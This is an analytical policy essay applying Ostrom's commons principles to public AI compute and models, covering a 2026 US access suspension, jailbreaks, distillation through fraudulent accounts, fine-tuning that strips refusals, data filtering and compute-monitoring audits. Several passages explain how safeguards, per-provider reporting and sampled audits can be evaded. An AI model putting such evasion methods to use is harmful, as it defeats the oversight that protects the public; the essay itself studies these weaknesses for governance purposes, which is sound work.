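Törbel's members decided whom to admit, whereas Anthropic chose the participants in Project Glasswing, its early Mythos scheme. In June 2026 the company extended the scheme from about 50 organisations to about 200, but did not name the new ones. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cited a Financial Times list of countries that included Britain, Canada, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and several EU members. None of the countries it named is in Africa or Latin America.

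At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Presumably it could not sort its customers by nationality that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now needed controls for sorting users this way.

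Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said a demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

The order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality, while NAIRR bases eligibility on location. A foreign doctoral student in Texas could therefore use most of NAIRR's machines, even though the same government had barred that student from Fable 5.

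A group of cybersecurity experts soon urged the Trump administration to ease the limits (BanklessTimes, *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions*, 2026). A lawsuit against the government challenged the restriction on foreign access (Hale, *'Way out of line'*, 2026), which also shocked technology firms in Canada (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026). Some early testers of Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. Constantin concluded that the export rule, not merit, explained who had kept access (*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

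On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions, and the administration did not publicly explain how it had picked them (Nordqvist, 2026). The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases future models, and the department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026).

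Hosted access is highly excludable in the sense that one company could shut out hundreds of millions of people in an evening, but the company was much less able to shut out only the people the government wanted to exclude.

### Hosted access for anyone

When anyone can open an account, the operator loses most of the user boundary and has to rely on the resource boundary. Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's search service requires a personal account, a minimum age of 18 and a supported country, and almost any attacker can meet these requirements. Anthropic's publicly available models have safeguards that block most cyber work for all users.

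Safeguards are a weaker barrier than they look, because the model still has the abilities they block. Anthropic tested its models on CVE Rediscovery, which, judging by its name, measures how well a model can rediscover publicly known software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone may use, scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 78.3 percent. A jailbreak that fully disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards would therefore have given any user about as much capability as vetted organisations had with Mythos 5.1, at least on this test.

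Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. But Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually, and doubts that any developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It aims to make them narrow or expensive and to detect those that succeed, which requires monitoring users after they gain access.

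Banned users can also come back, sometimes through many accounts at once. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it did not sell in China. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The developer making the copy never sees the original's weights, and the copy is usually weaker, but it can gain a good deal of the original's skill without the original's development costs or safeguards.

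Those figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. A heavy user could reach that in a few weeks, so a per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would also restrict honest users. Anthropic's identity checks for vetted users would be a better obstacle, since 24,000 passports with matching faces are hard to obtain. But requiring a passport from everyone would drive away many of the people a public model is meant to serve.

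Distillation also weakens the boundary if it passes an ability from a hosted model to one with published weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi models. A provider can close a user's account on a hosted model, but nobody can shut users out of a model whose weights are public.

### Published weights

Apertus, the Swiss public model, comes with very few conditions. Its makers published it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, including for profit. They also ask users to accept an acceptable-use policy. The makers cannot enforce these boundary rules by cutting off access, because they do not run the machines on which people use the model. A court could still punish a known violator.

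Under the Apertus terms, people can ask the makers to remove personal data about them. The makers cannot change copies that others already have, so they said they would provide a filter that screens such data out of the model's answers, and strongly advised users to download it every six months. A user who wants the personal data will not download the filter, and any safety update would have the same problem.

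On 12 June, by contrast, Anthropic could obey the order the same day. If Fable 5's weights had been published, the government could have ordered the company to take down its own copy, but the copies on other people's disks would have gone on working. Publishers also cannot stop others from changing the model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that less than 200 dollars of further training removed most of the refusals from an open model. Publishing the weights therefore removes the boundaries around both users and risky requests. In Ostrom's terms, the weights are then under open access, whatever the licence requires.

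### Leaving the dangerous material out

Once a model is published, the only boundary that can still hold is one on what went into it. If a model never learned how to enhance a virus, removing its refusals will not give users that knowledge. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. To find these documents, they searched for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge the documents the search caught. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats, and about as well on everything else. The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted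 learning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at a third of its top speed does that in about ten hours, so computing power is no obstacle. The harder part for an attacker is finding and cleaning the equivalent of more than 2,000 books on a specialised subject, which would stop many amateurs but probably not a government laboratory.

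In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging for public models, since their makers will presumably want to make them larger.

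Filtering dangerous information out of training data has limits that better filters will not remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information if it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Models now routinely work with search tools, so filtering protects less than it would if they answered only from memory. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge about a few pathogens is a small and fairly separate part of what people write, but skill at breaking into computers is mostly skill at understanding programs, so filtering it out would leave a model unable to program.

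A public programme could still require developers, as a condition of release, to filter a model's training data and test the model against an attacker who trains it further.

### When others publish anyway

Even if a public body guards its own model carefully, somebody else may publish a similar one. In late October 2026 the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The best published models are still behind the best hosted ones, but only by months.

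This is a strong form of leakage. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can start using one of these models the same day, without a photo ID, real or fake. Strict boundaries therefore matter most for abilities that no published model has yet. For abilities that published models already have, they mainly inconvenience honest users.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made a more general version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposing to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools such as search engines. That comparison is right for a single decision but can go wrong over a series of them. If each new release is 5 percent more dangerous than what is already available, each one looks harmless, but after ten releases the public has something 63 percent more dangerous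 than at the start.

### The case for openness

The most serious argument for publishing models is about power. A handful of American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. If the same companies also decide who may use the strongest models, and one government can overrule them overnight, then excluding users protects the companies' position as well as the public. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. That may be sensible for a company, but it is worrying for a country whose hospitals depend on the model.

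The events of June 2026 are good evidence for this argument. ENISA had done nothing wrong, but it lost a tool for defending European networks because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. An agency running Apertus on its own machines would have kept its model. The irreversibility of publication is a serious drawback when a model turns out to be dangerous, but here it is the whole attraction, because nobody can take the weights back from an agency or a small country.

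Openness also helps research and defence. Scientists can examine published weights, repeat each other's experiments and adapt a model to a language that no large company finds profitable. Users can keep confidential material on their own computers, whereas Anthropic by default stores Mythos users' inputs for 30 days. A scheme for vetted defenders favours those who are easy to vet. A bank has certificates and a security team, while the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may have neither. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting such volunteers apply for its lowest tier, but they have to know it exists.

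However, independence still means using a less capable model. An agency defending a power grid with Apertus would have been at a disadvantage against an attacker with a frontier model. Publishing a model also does little to reduce the concentration of computing power, because a frontier model needs many chips to run as well as to train.

The argument about power is strongest against boundaries that a few firms and one state draw for everybody. It is weaker against having any boundary at all, since it gives a resident of Lima no reason to want a pathogen-design tool on every laptop. Törbel kept outsiders off its pasture, but under a written rule that villagers could read and had helped make. Anthropic has at least published its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In June neither helped ENISA, which had already satisfied the company but was shut out by a rule it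 had no say in.

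## Who makes the rules, and who pays?

In the long-lived irrigation systems, the farmers who cleaned the canals also took the water and voted on the rules, so Ostrom's second principle, that burdens match benefits, and her third, collective choice, applied to the same people. With public compute they apply to different people, because taxpayers buy the machines, researchers and firms use them, and officials write the rules. The people misuse could harm may live anywhere.

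### From application to report

An American researcher who wants computing time from NAIRR writes a proposal of up to three pages. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) report in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* that at least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. The reviewers apply six criteria, none of which concerns the harm that the results could do: how well the proposal fits the programme's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR's resources, how experienced the team is and whether its estimate of computing time is sound.

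A matching committee then assigns the selected projects to machines, and may change the amount of computing or the machine that applicants requested. Every organisation that provides a resource has a seat on the committee, but Dahan and colleagues mention no seats for users. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Successful applicants hear within three months.

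Users get computing time for free but must report on their work. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own staff, lists short updates after one month and six months, a three-page final report, and results that are as open as possible. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests have no upper limit, but the program doesn't fund the research itself, so applicants need their own funding. NSF began cancelling large numbers of research grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Scientists who lose their grants may therefore be unable to use the free computing time.

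In Europe, the application process depends on the size of the request. The AI factories grant small and medium requests first come, first served, according to ADRA. A panel of experts reviews large requests after each of two monthly cut-off dates. Under the terms of a 2024 call, EuroHPC JU's peer-review office emails the result, the applicant accepts the award online, and the centre that hosts the supercomputer gets in touch. The project leader must report on the results, and on how well the machine served the project, within three months of finishing.

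Those comments are one of the few ways a European user can influence the programme. The Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating states, makes the main decisions. It approves the projects that receive time on the largest machines, and in April 2026 it appointed the members of its advisory groups on infrastructure and research, according to decisions published by EuroHPC JU. A user may sit on an advisory group but has no vote on the Board. American users can attend NAIRR's monthly office hours or file a support ticket.

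Would-be users also lobby. In March 2026 KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked officials to reserve the gigafactories' capacity for European organisations, with priority for start-ups, smaller firms and research institutions. The proposal may be good policy, but it is still a request to the officials who make the rules.

Britain involves its users more, though only in applying the rules. Under the terms published by UKRI (2026), applicants to the AI Research Resource review each other's proposals. They have three or four weeks, and anyone who misses the deadline, or who gives consistently low marks without good reason, loses their own application. Applicants might be tempted to mark down rivals, but UKRI (2025) uses a scoring method in which the marks they give others do not affect their own position. (One simple way to do this is to split applicants into two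 pools with separate quotas and have each pool review the other.) Applicants may have to review work from outside their own field, according to the British government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*. A physicist can perhaps judge whether a biology proposal is well planned, but is much less likely to notice that it could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

The lack of a vote departs from Ostrom's third principle, but giving individual researchers one might not help much. NAIRR expects projects to finish within 12 months, so someone who spent that year getting a bad rule changed would be gone before the new one took effect. Ostrom's farmers, by contrast, expected their grandchildren to work the same land. Universities and research institutes would make better voting members because they will still be applying in ten years.

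### Who pays

Among European governments, the second principle works much as it did among the Philippine irrigators. The EU paid half of the 568 million euros spent on buying the largest class of supercomputers, and 35 percent of the 153 million spent on mid-sized machines and upgrades, according to Axner (2026), a EuroHPC official. The EU and the states that paid the rest each allocate computing time in proportion to their contributions. Individual users pay nothing. By January, EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each (a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer).

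NAIRR depends partly on companies' goodwill. Dahan and colleagues noted that in January 2026 contributions from the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause". A company can stop lending chips to scientists without losing anything it needs, unlike irrigators, who soon run short of water if they stop cleaning the canal.

Provision of shared machines also includes work such as fixing software, cleaning datasets and helping newcomers, and the rule for dividing computing time affects whether users do it. In an invented example, a machine has ten user groups and supplies 500 units of computing time a year if none of them helps. Each day's work by a group adds 10 units. A group can spare up to five days, so the machine supplies 1,000 units if all ten work five days. A day's work is worthwhile to a group only if it gets more than 4 extra units in return. The table shows what happens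 when one group works four days and the others work five.

| Rule | Shares when everyone helps | What the group loses by skipping a day | Does it pay to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | 250 each for the best three, 125 each for the next two, nothing for the other five | 2.5, 1.25 or nothing | No |
| Equal shares | 100 each | 1 | No |
| In proportion to work | 100 each | 19 | Yes |
| Equal shares, but only for groups that did all five days | 100 each | 100 | Yes |

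Under equal shares, all ten groups have reason to stop helping, and each ends up with 50 units. If all had helped, each would have had 100 units in return for effort worth 20. The merit rule gives the time to the best projects, which is presumably the purpose of the programme, but it also gives groups reason to stop helping.

Dividing the time in proportion to work fixes this but creates other problems. A one-person laboratory with an excellent idea and no days to spare gets nothing. If money counted as work, a firm that paid for 50 days while the other nine groups did 45 between them would receive 53 percent of the time. Combining merit and work does better. If the panel awarded three quarters of the time by merit and divided the rest by work, even the lowest-ranked group would lose 4.8 units by skipping a day, more than the 4 it would save. Britain's review duty resembles the last row,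 since applicants who don't do the reviews get nothing.

Safety work has the same structure as upkeep, except that outsiders receive most of the benefit. The simplest remedy is for the operator to set aside units for safety testing before dividing the rest. If it set aside 50 of the 1,000 units, each group would lose 5 under equal shares, and no group could save any by opting out.

### Conditions, licences and cooperatives

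Advocates of a commons want users to give back more than a report. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises a proposal by the Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future, two European policy organisations. Governments would attach conditions to publicly funded computing so that it serves public goals. To keep private firms from capturing the value, anyone who benefits would have to follow the same governance principles. Such conditions are easy to enforce while a project is running, because the operator controls access. NAIRR already imposes one by requiring open results.

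However, conditions that promote openness can work against safety. The same proposal calls for public models that are permanently open, democratically governed and as close to the frontier as possible. No democratic body can control how people use weights that are already public, so any safety condition would have to apply before release. For example, the rules could bar teams from publishing a model trained on the public machine until it has passed tests for dangerous abilities.

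In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Anastasia Stasenko, who founded the AI company Pleias, proposes a licence that would extend copyleft to model weights. Copyleft, the principle behind much free software, lets anyone change a program but requires them to share the new version on the same terms. Under an AI copyleft, companies that sold access to the model would also pay a share of the revenue to the commons that produced it. The people who depend on the model would govern it as a cooperative, as members do in credit unions, and the revenue would pay for the next training run. Stasenko acknowledges that none of this exists at full scale.

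A cooperative would struggle to raise enough money this way at first. With a 5 percent share of revenue, it would need companies to earn 1 billion dollars a year from its model to cover 50 million dollars a year in training costs. Its model would also have to be enough better than models with free licences, such as Apertus, to justify the payment. Collecting the money is less of a problem, because companies that sell services to the public are easy to find. The licence helps with provision but does not address misuse, since someone who runs the model on a private computer to write fraudulent letters does not sell a service and so owes nothing.

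User cooperatives would also struggle to afford the largest machines. If NAIRR's 900 or so teams had to buy EuroHPC's largest class of machine together, each would owe about 630,000 euros before electricity. Most could not pay that, so a government or company would have to put up the money and would probably want control in return. Cooperatives look more realistic for data, which many people can contribute in small amounts. In Isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), people would grant "computational warrants", each permitting one agreed use of their information. This would give contributors a say over what goes into a model, but the plan explicitly leaves the models and their output ungoverned.

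In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) offer a set of questions for people who share data and want to govern it together. Several of them worked at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, and the Mozilla Foundation also published the framework. Some questions help a group evaluate its governance against each of Ostrom's principles, and others help it design rules for each part of the enterprise, including money, shared values, contributors' time and behaviour in the community forum. The questions include whether members should vote on important matters themselves or elect representatives, and which disputes they should settle among themselves or take to court. NAIRR clearly sets out who may use the resource and what they must publish, but not how users could change a rule.

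Ruhaak and colleagues also change the third principle, giving a say to everyone the rules affect, whereas Ostrom gave one to the people who take from the resource. In a data commons, both groups are fairly easy to identify. If a hospital shares patient records, the patients might not use the data, but the hospital has their names and can ask them.

### Who speaks for the victims?

Nobody can list everyone a dangerous model might harm. If only users write the rules, as with the 1,000 scientists and their biology model, the people an epidemic would harm have no say. Giving a say to everyone at risk would mean including the whole world.

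Stern's phrase "interested and affected parties" describes the aim but leaves open who gets a seat. This approach works best for harms whose victims are already organised. Banks lose money to AI-assisted fraud, and hospitals suffer break-ins, so a public programme could give each sector a place on the board that sets the terms of use. Both know the damage and bear part of it, somewhat like Ostrom's irrigators. For an epidemic, the nearest equivalent is a public health agency, which knows the subject but doesn't stand to lose much more than anyone else.

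A second answer is to choose ordinary people by lot. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both governments and AI companies. It appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies and the US and Chinese governments are in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will do so only if they trust the others. If so, they would need assurance that the others will cooperate, but not a world authority. That assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds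 can't be that witness.

Whether that is right depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose two countries get 10 each if both slow down and 4 each if both race. If one races alone, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A country should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so, and a trusted witness could raise its estimate past that point. But if racing alone is worth 12, racing gives a better result whatever the other country does, and a witness wouldn't change its choice. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin the leader too. Officials who expect to win and don't expect ruin will value a lead much more.

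A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described how people around the world could draft a constitution for AI in three stages. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss it with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The result would carry moral weight, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, but no court could enforce it.

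Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers reflect a narrower range of values than the world's people hold. Weinberg (2026), of Carnegie California, argues more generally that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. The companies' record is another reason for doubt. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard version. Yet a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams to test forms of public input, but nothing on a larger scale followed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels for judging such efforts by how much decision-making power they transfer. Anthropic's and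 OpenAI's efforts would rank low because the companies kept the final say.

A randomly chosen assembly can at least work on a smaller scale. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes one in which 40 Americans from 21 states spent eight days on the risks of AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a randomly selected council to work on the constitutions of AI models, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants assemblies to feed into the UN's talks on AI governance. It would be harder to give a global assembly power. If its 1,000 members were drawn in proportion to population, India and China would have about 180 each and the United States about 40. That would be a fair sample of the people at risk, but US companies own most of the world's AI compute. The assembly could embarrass those companies, and perhaps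 persuade other governments to act, but it could not make the companies comply.

The third answer, seats for states, has more power behind it because governments can tax, license and prosecute. In principle, each government also represents its own users, taxpayers and potential victims together. Sharing the cost among states also changes how each payer's cost of screening compares with its benefit. In the scientists' case, screening costs 500,000 dollars a year and prevents 10 million in expected harm. If every country paid in proportion to its population, a country with 1 percent of the world's people would pay 5,000 and prevent 100,000 in expected harm to its own citizens. Ostrom's second principle would then hold among states, with safety as the benefit, though each country could still save its 5,000 by letting the others pay.

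States are imperfect representatives, though. Some don't answer to their own people, and some want the dangerous ability for their armed forces. A single government issued the June 2026 order that cut off Fable 5, without the agreement of the foreign users it shut out. The division of votes among states also matters. The states that pay the most usually expect the most votes, but a poor country may face as much danger as a rich one.

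### Should safety be put to a vote?

Safety rules seem to need knowledge that neither a randomly chosen assembly nor a meeting of users has. Xiyue (2026) addresses this problem in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* by separating four tasks. An assembly is well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. Diagnosing a technical incident needs specialists who can work fast, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. For emergencies, an assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

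This division is persuasive because experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits. That is a judgement about values, and most of the people who would be harmed had no part in it. The public may well be more cautious. In a poll that Austin cites, 63 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place.

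Values and expertise are harder to separate in practice. An assembly might decide that a shared biology model may have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an epidemic, but nobody can measure a risk that small. Experts would have to turn the limit into rules they can check, such as which requests the model must refuse, and would make many judgements about how cautious to be. The assembly could ask them to publish those judgements, and could also hear from experts who disagree.

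Users can still help make the rules, because they know which precautions get in the way of honest work. Like the Maine lobster fishers, they may also be readier to follow rules they have influenced. If an outside body required the 1,000 scientists to screen requests and told them what the screening must catch, the scientists could choose the method. They would pick one that costs each of them 300 dollars a year in delays over one that costs 500 and catches the same amount, and nobody outside the group would have reason to object.

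## Who can watch the users, and to whom do the watchers answer?

Monitoring takes little effort in many long-lived commons because the way people share the resource already keeps them in view of each other. Farmers in Valencia are already standing by the canal while they wait for water. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian irrigation system in which farmers water one section of the fields at a time. This saves water and puts everyone irrigating on a given day in the same place, so neighbours can see a farmer who takes water out of turn. Irrigators in New Mexico follow the same pattern.

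A forest is harder to watch because it covers a lot of ground, a thief needs only an hour in it, and the neighbours have no other reason to go there. Many villages therefore hire guards, and researchers have tried to measure whether the guards do any good.

### Guards in the Himalaya

In the Kumaon hills of northern India, nearly 3,000 village councils control 35 percent of the hill forests, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation. Villagers elect the leaders from among themselves, choose the guards and fine people who break the rules. Agrawal and Yadama found that Kumaon forests were in better condition the more months a guard worked. A guard's wage is about the same for 30 households as for 100, so small councils struggle to pay it, while very large groups cost more to watch. Among 28 Kumaon councils, it was the medium-sized ones that raised the money.

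The later Indian study, by contrast, found that forests with village guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006), in *Explaining Success on the Commons*, scored 95 community-run forests in Himachal Pradesh from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), averaging the opinions of upper- and lower-caste men and women, a forest department guard and their own investigators. The mean was 3.23. Only 15 of the forests had a village guard, and those 15 scored 1.22 points lower than the rest after adjustment for some two dozen other factors, such as altitude and grazing. Guards are unlikely to have caused so much damage, which supports the researchers' view that villagers hire them once a forest is in trouble.

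Statistics about AI misuse have the same problem. A service may ban many accounts because its users are unusually bad or because its monitors are unusually good, and we can't tell which from the number of bans alone.

In experiments, researchers choose where monitoring begins, which makes its effects easier to separate from the condition of the resource. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises experiments in six countries on three kinds of resource. Community monitoring had modest positive effects, even when governments or charities set it up from outside. That is mildly encouraging for shared AI infrastructure, where outsiders would have to set up most of the monitoring.

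It also matters who employs the guards. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of two forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, the households paid two guards and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study. Two forests are not much evidence, but they fit the wider count, in which accountable monitors had the highest ratio of supporting to contrary cases, 11.7. There is a hint of the same pattern in the Himachal Pradesh data, where forests were in better condition when several people competed for seats on the body that ran them, though good forests may also attract more candidates.

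### What a compute operator can see

The scheduling software on a supercomputer works a little like the Peruvian rotation. It has to record who is running a job, on how many chips and for how long in order to assign turns, so the operator gets a log of everybody's use with almost no extra work. For problems like overgrazing, such as a team taking more than its allowance, this log is as effective as watching the canal in person.

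Since 2024, some researchers have wanted to build regulation on these records. Compute providers could protect customers' models and data from theft, keep records, verify facts about customers and sometimes cut off those who break the rules. The records would contain high-level information, such as how much compute each customer used. Verification would require more work, because providers would have to check that customers are who they claim to be and confirm particular facts about their activities or the AI systems they are building.

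The records suit some rules much better than others. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody can hide that from the owner of the chips. A rule requiring developers to tell the government before training a model this large is therefore easy to monitor. But a safety standard also has to cover small jobs, which can be more dangerous than large ones. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models further training on biological threats, which would take about one five-millionth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. A harmless climate simulation might fill the whole machine for a week.

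Whether a job meets a safety standard depends on its purpose and content, which chip-hours don't measure. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect because they can weigh uranium.

Commercial providers have two further difficulties. They earn money from the customers they would be reporting, and each sees only its own part of a customer's work. Suppose a rule made providers report any customer that used more than a million chip-hours in three months. A customer could use 400,000 from each of three providers in that time, or 1.2 million in all, and no provider would have to report it. Providers would have to pool their records to detect this, which would mean sharing commercial information with rivals or with a government.

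A public centre has an advantage over most commercial clouds because its users have already written down what they want the machine for. Staff could compare each project's work with its proposal and ask, for example, why a project on crop diseases has downloaded a collection of human virus sequences. They would need to look at data and code as well as computing hours, and at least one of them would have to know enough biology to find the download odd.

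### Logging every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a detailed four-step scheme for this kind of record-keeping. Its purpose is narrower than that of a safety standard. Outsiders would check how much of an AI company's compute goes into making its models more capable, to verify that the company has slowed down. In the paper's illustration, that share is 66 percent for a company that is not holding back and 20 percent for one that is.

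1. Log. The company records every job and the GPU-hours it used, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account behind it. For research jobs, the log also covers the code and datasets. For customers' requests, it covers the model, the number of tokens and the transcript, except where the customer has a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the company does not keep the text.
2. Classify. The company converts all its chips to one unit and estimates how many stood idle. AI systems and human staff then sort the jobs into those that add to capabilities and those that do not. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
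3. Disclose. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals, its methods and its estimated error. It also describes around 30 projects that it labelled as not adding to capabilities, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. Verify. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but this is their own estimate for a system that nobody has built. If the figure means 6 percent of a company's compute, the margin for OpenAI, which was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is around 100,000, or four machines the size of JUPITER. That is precise enough to check whether a share has fallen from 66 percent to 20 percent, but far too coarse to find one dangerous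 project.

The random draw of 30 projects is also good at catching large diversions of compute and poor at catching small ones. Suppose a company has mislabelled some projects as harmless, and they use 10 percent of the compute in that category. The chance that at least one of them is among the 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If they use only 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent for one disclosure, but a year of fortnightly disclosures means 780 draws, and the company would almost certainly be caught. A project that uses one ten-thousandth of the compute has only about a 7 percent chance of being drawn in the whole year. Drawing projects in proportion to their size is therefore the wrong method when a small job can do great harm.

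A shared facility could still copy much of the scheme. If NAIRR's machines logged code and datasets, their operators would know far more about the purpose of each project than they can learn from chip-hours. They could also draw more dangerous projects for inspection more often, checking work on pathogens frequently and work on galaxies rarely. The 6 percent figure would not carry over, because it concerns how companies divide their compute, and judging whether research could hurt people is a different and probably harder task.

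Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still lie, staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and a company could move work to someone else's computers. They want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has legal consequences, beginning with the safety framework required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later perhaps in financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to have them checked carefully within the company before publishing them.

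### After a download

None of this works for published weights. Once someone has downloaded Apertus, its makers receive no log of requests and can't tell whether that person has trained the model further. If the person rents chips to run it, the cloud provider knows the customer's name and the hours used, but may know nothing about the content of the requests. If the person owns the chips, nobody else can monitor the use.

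The remaining option is to watch for the effects. Banks can look for patterns of fraud, software maintainers can look for attacks, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for. They would all do this anyway, and they see the attempt or the harm, not the preparation. This is like a village checking timber at the market instead of posting a guard in the forest, which can work only if thieves have to pass through the market.

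### Nineteen attackers and five thousand suspects

The provider of a hosted model can read users' requests, so the difficulty is their volume. Suppose a service has a million users, 20 of whom are planning serious misuse. Over a year, its monitor catches 95 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. Few real monitors are likely to do as well. It would still flag about 5,000 innocent people along with 19 who are planning serious misuse, so only about one flag in 264 would be correct.

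If a reviewer needs half an hour for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work, which a large company can afford. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has cleared 200 harmless people in a row will clear the next one without much thought. The review would also miss one of the 20, who was never flagged.

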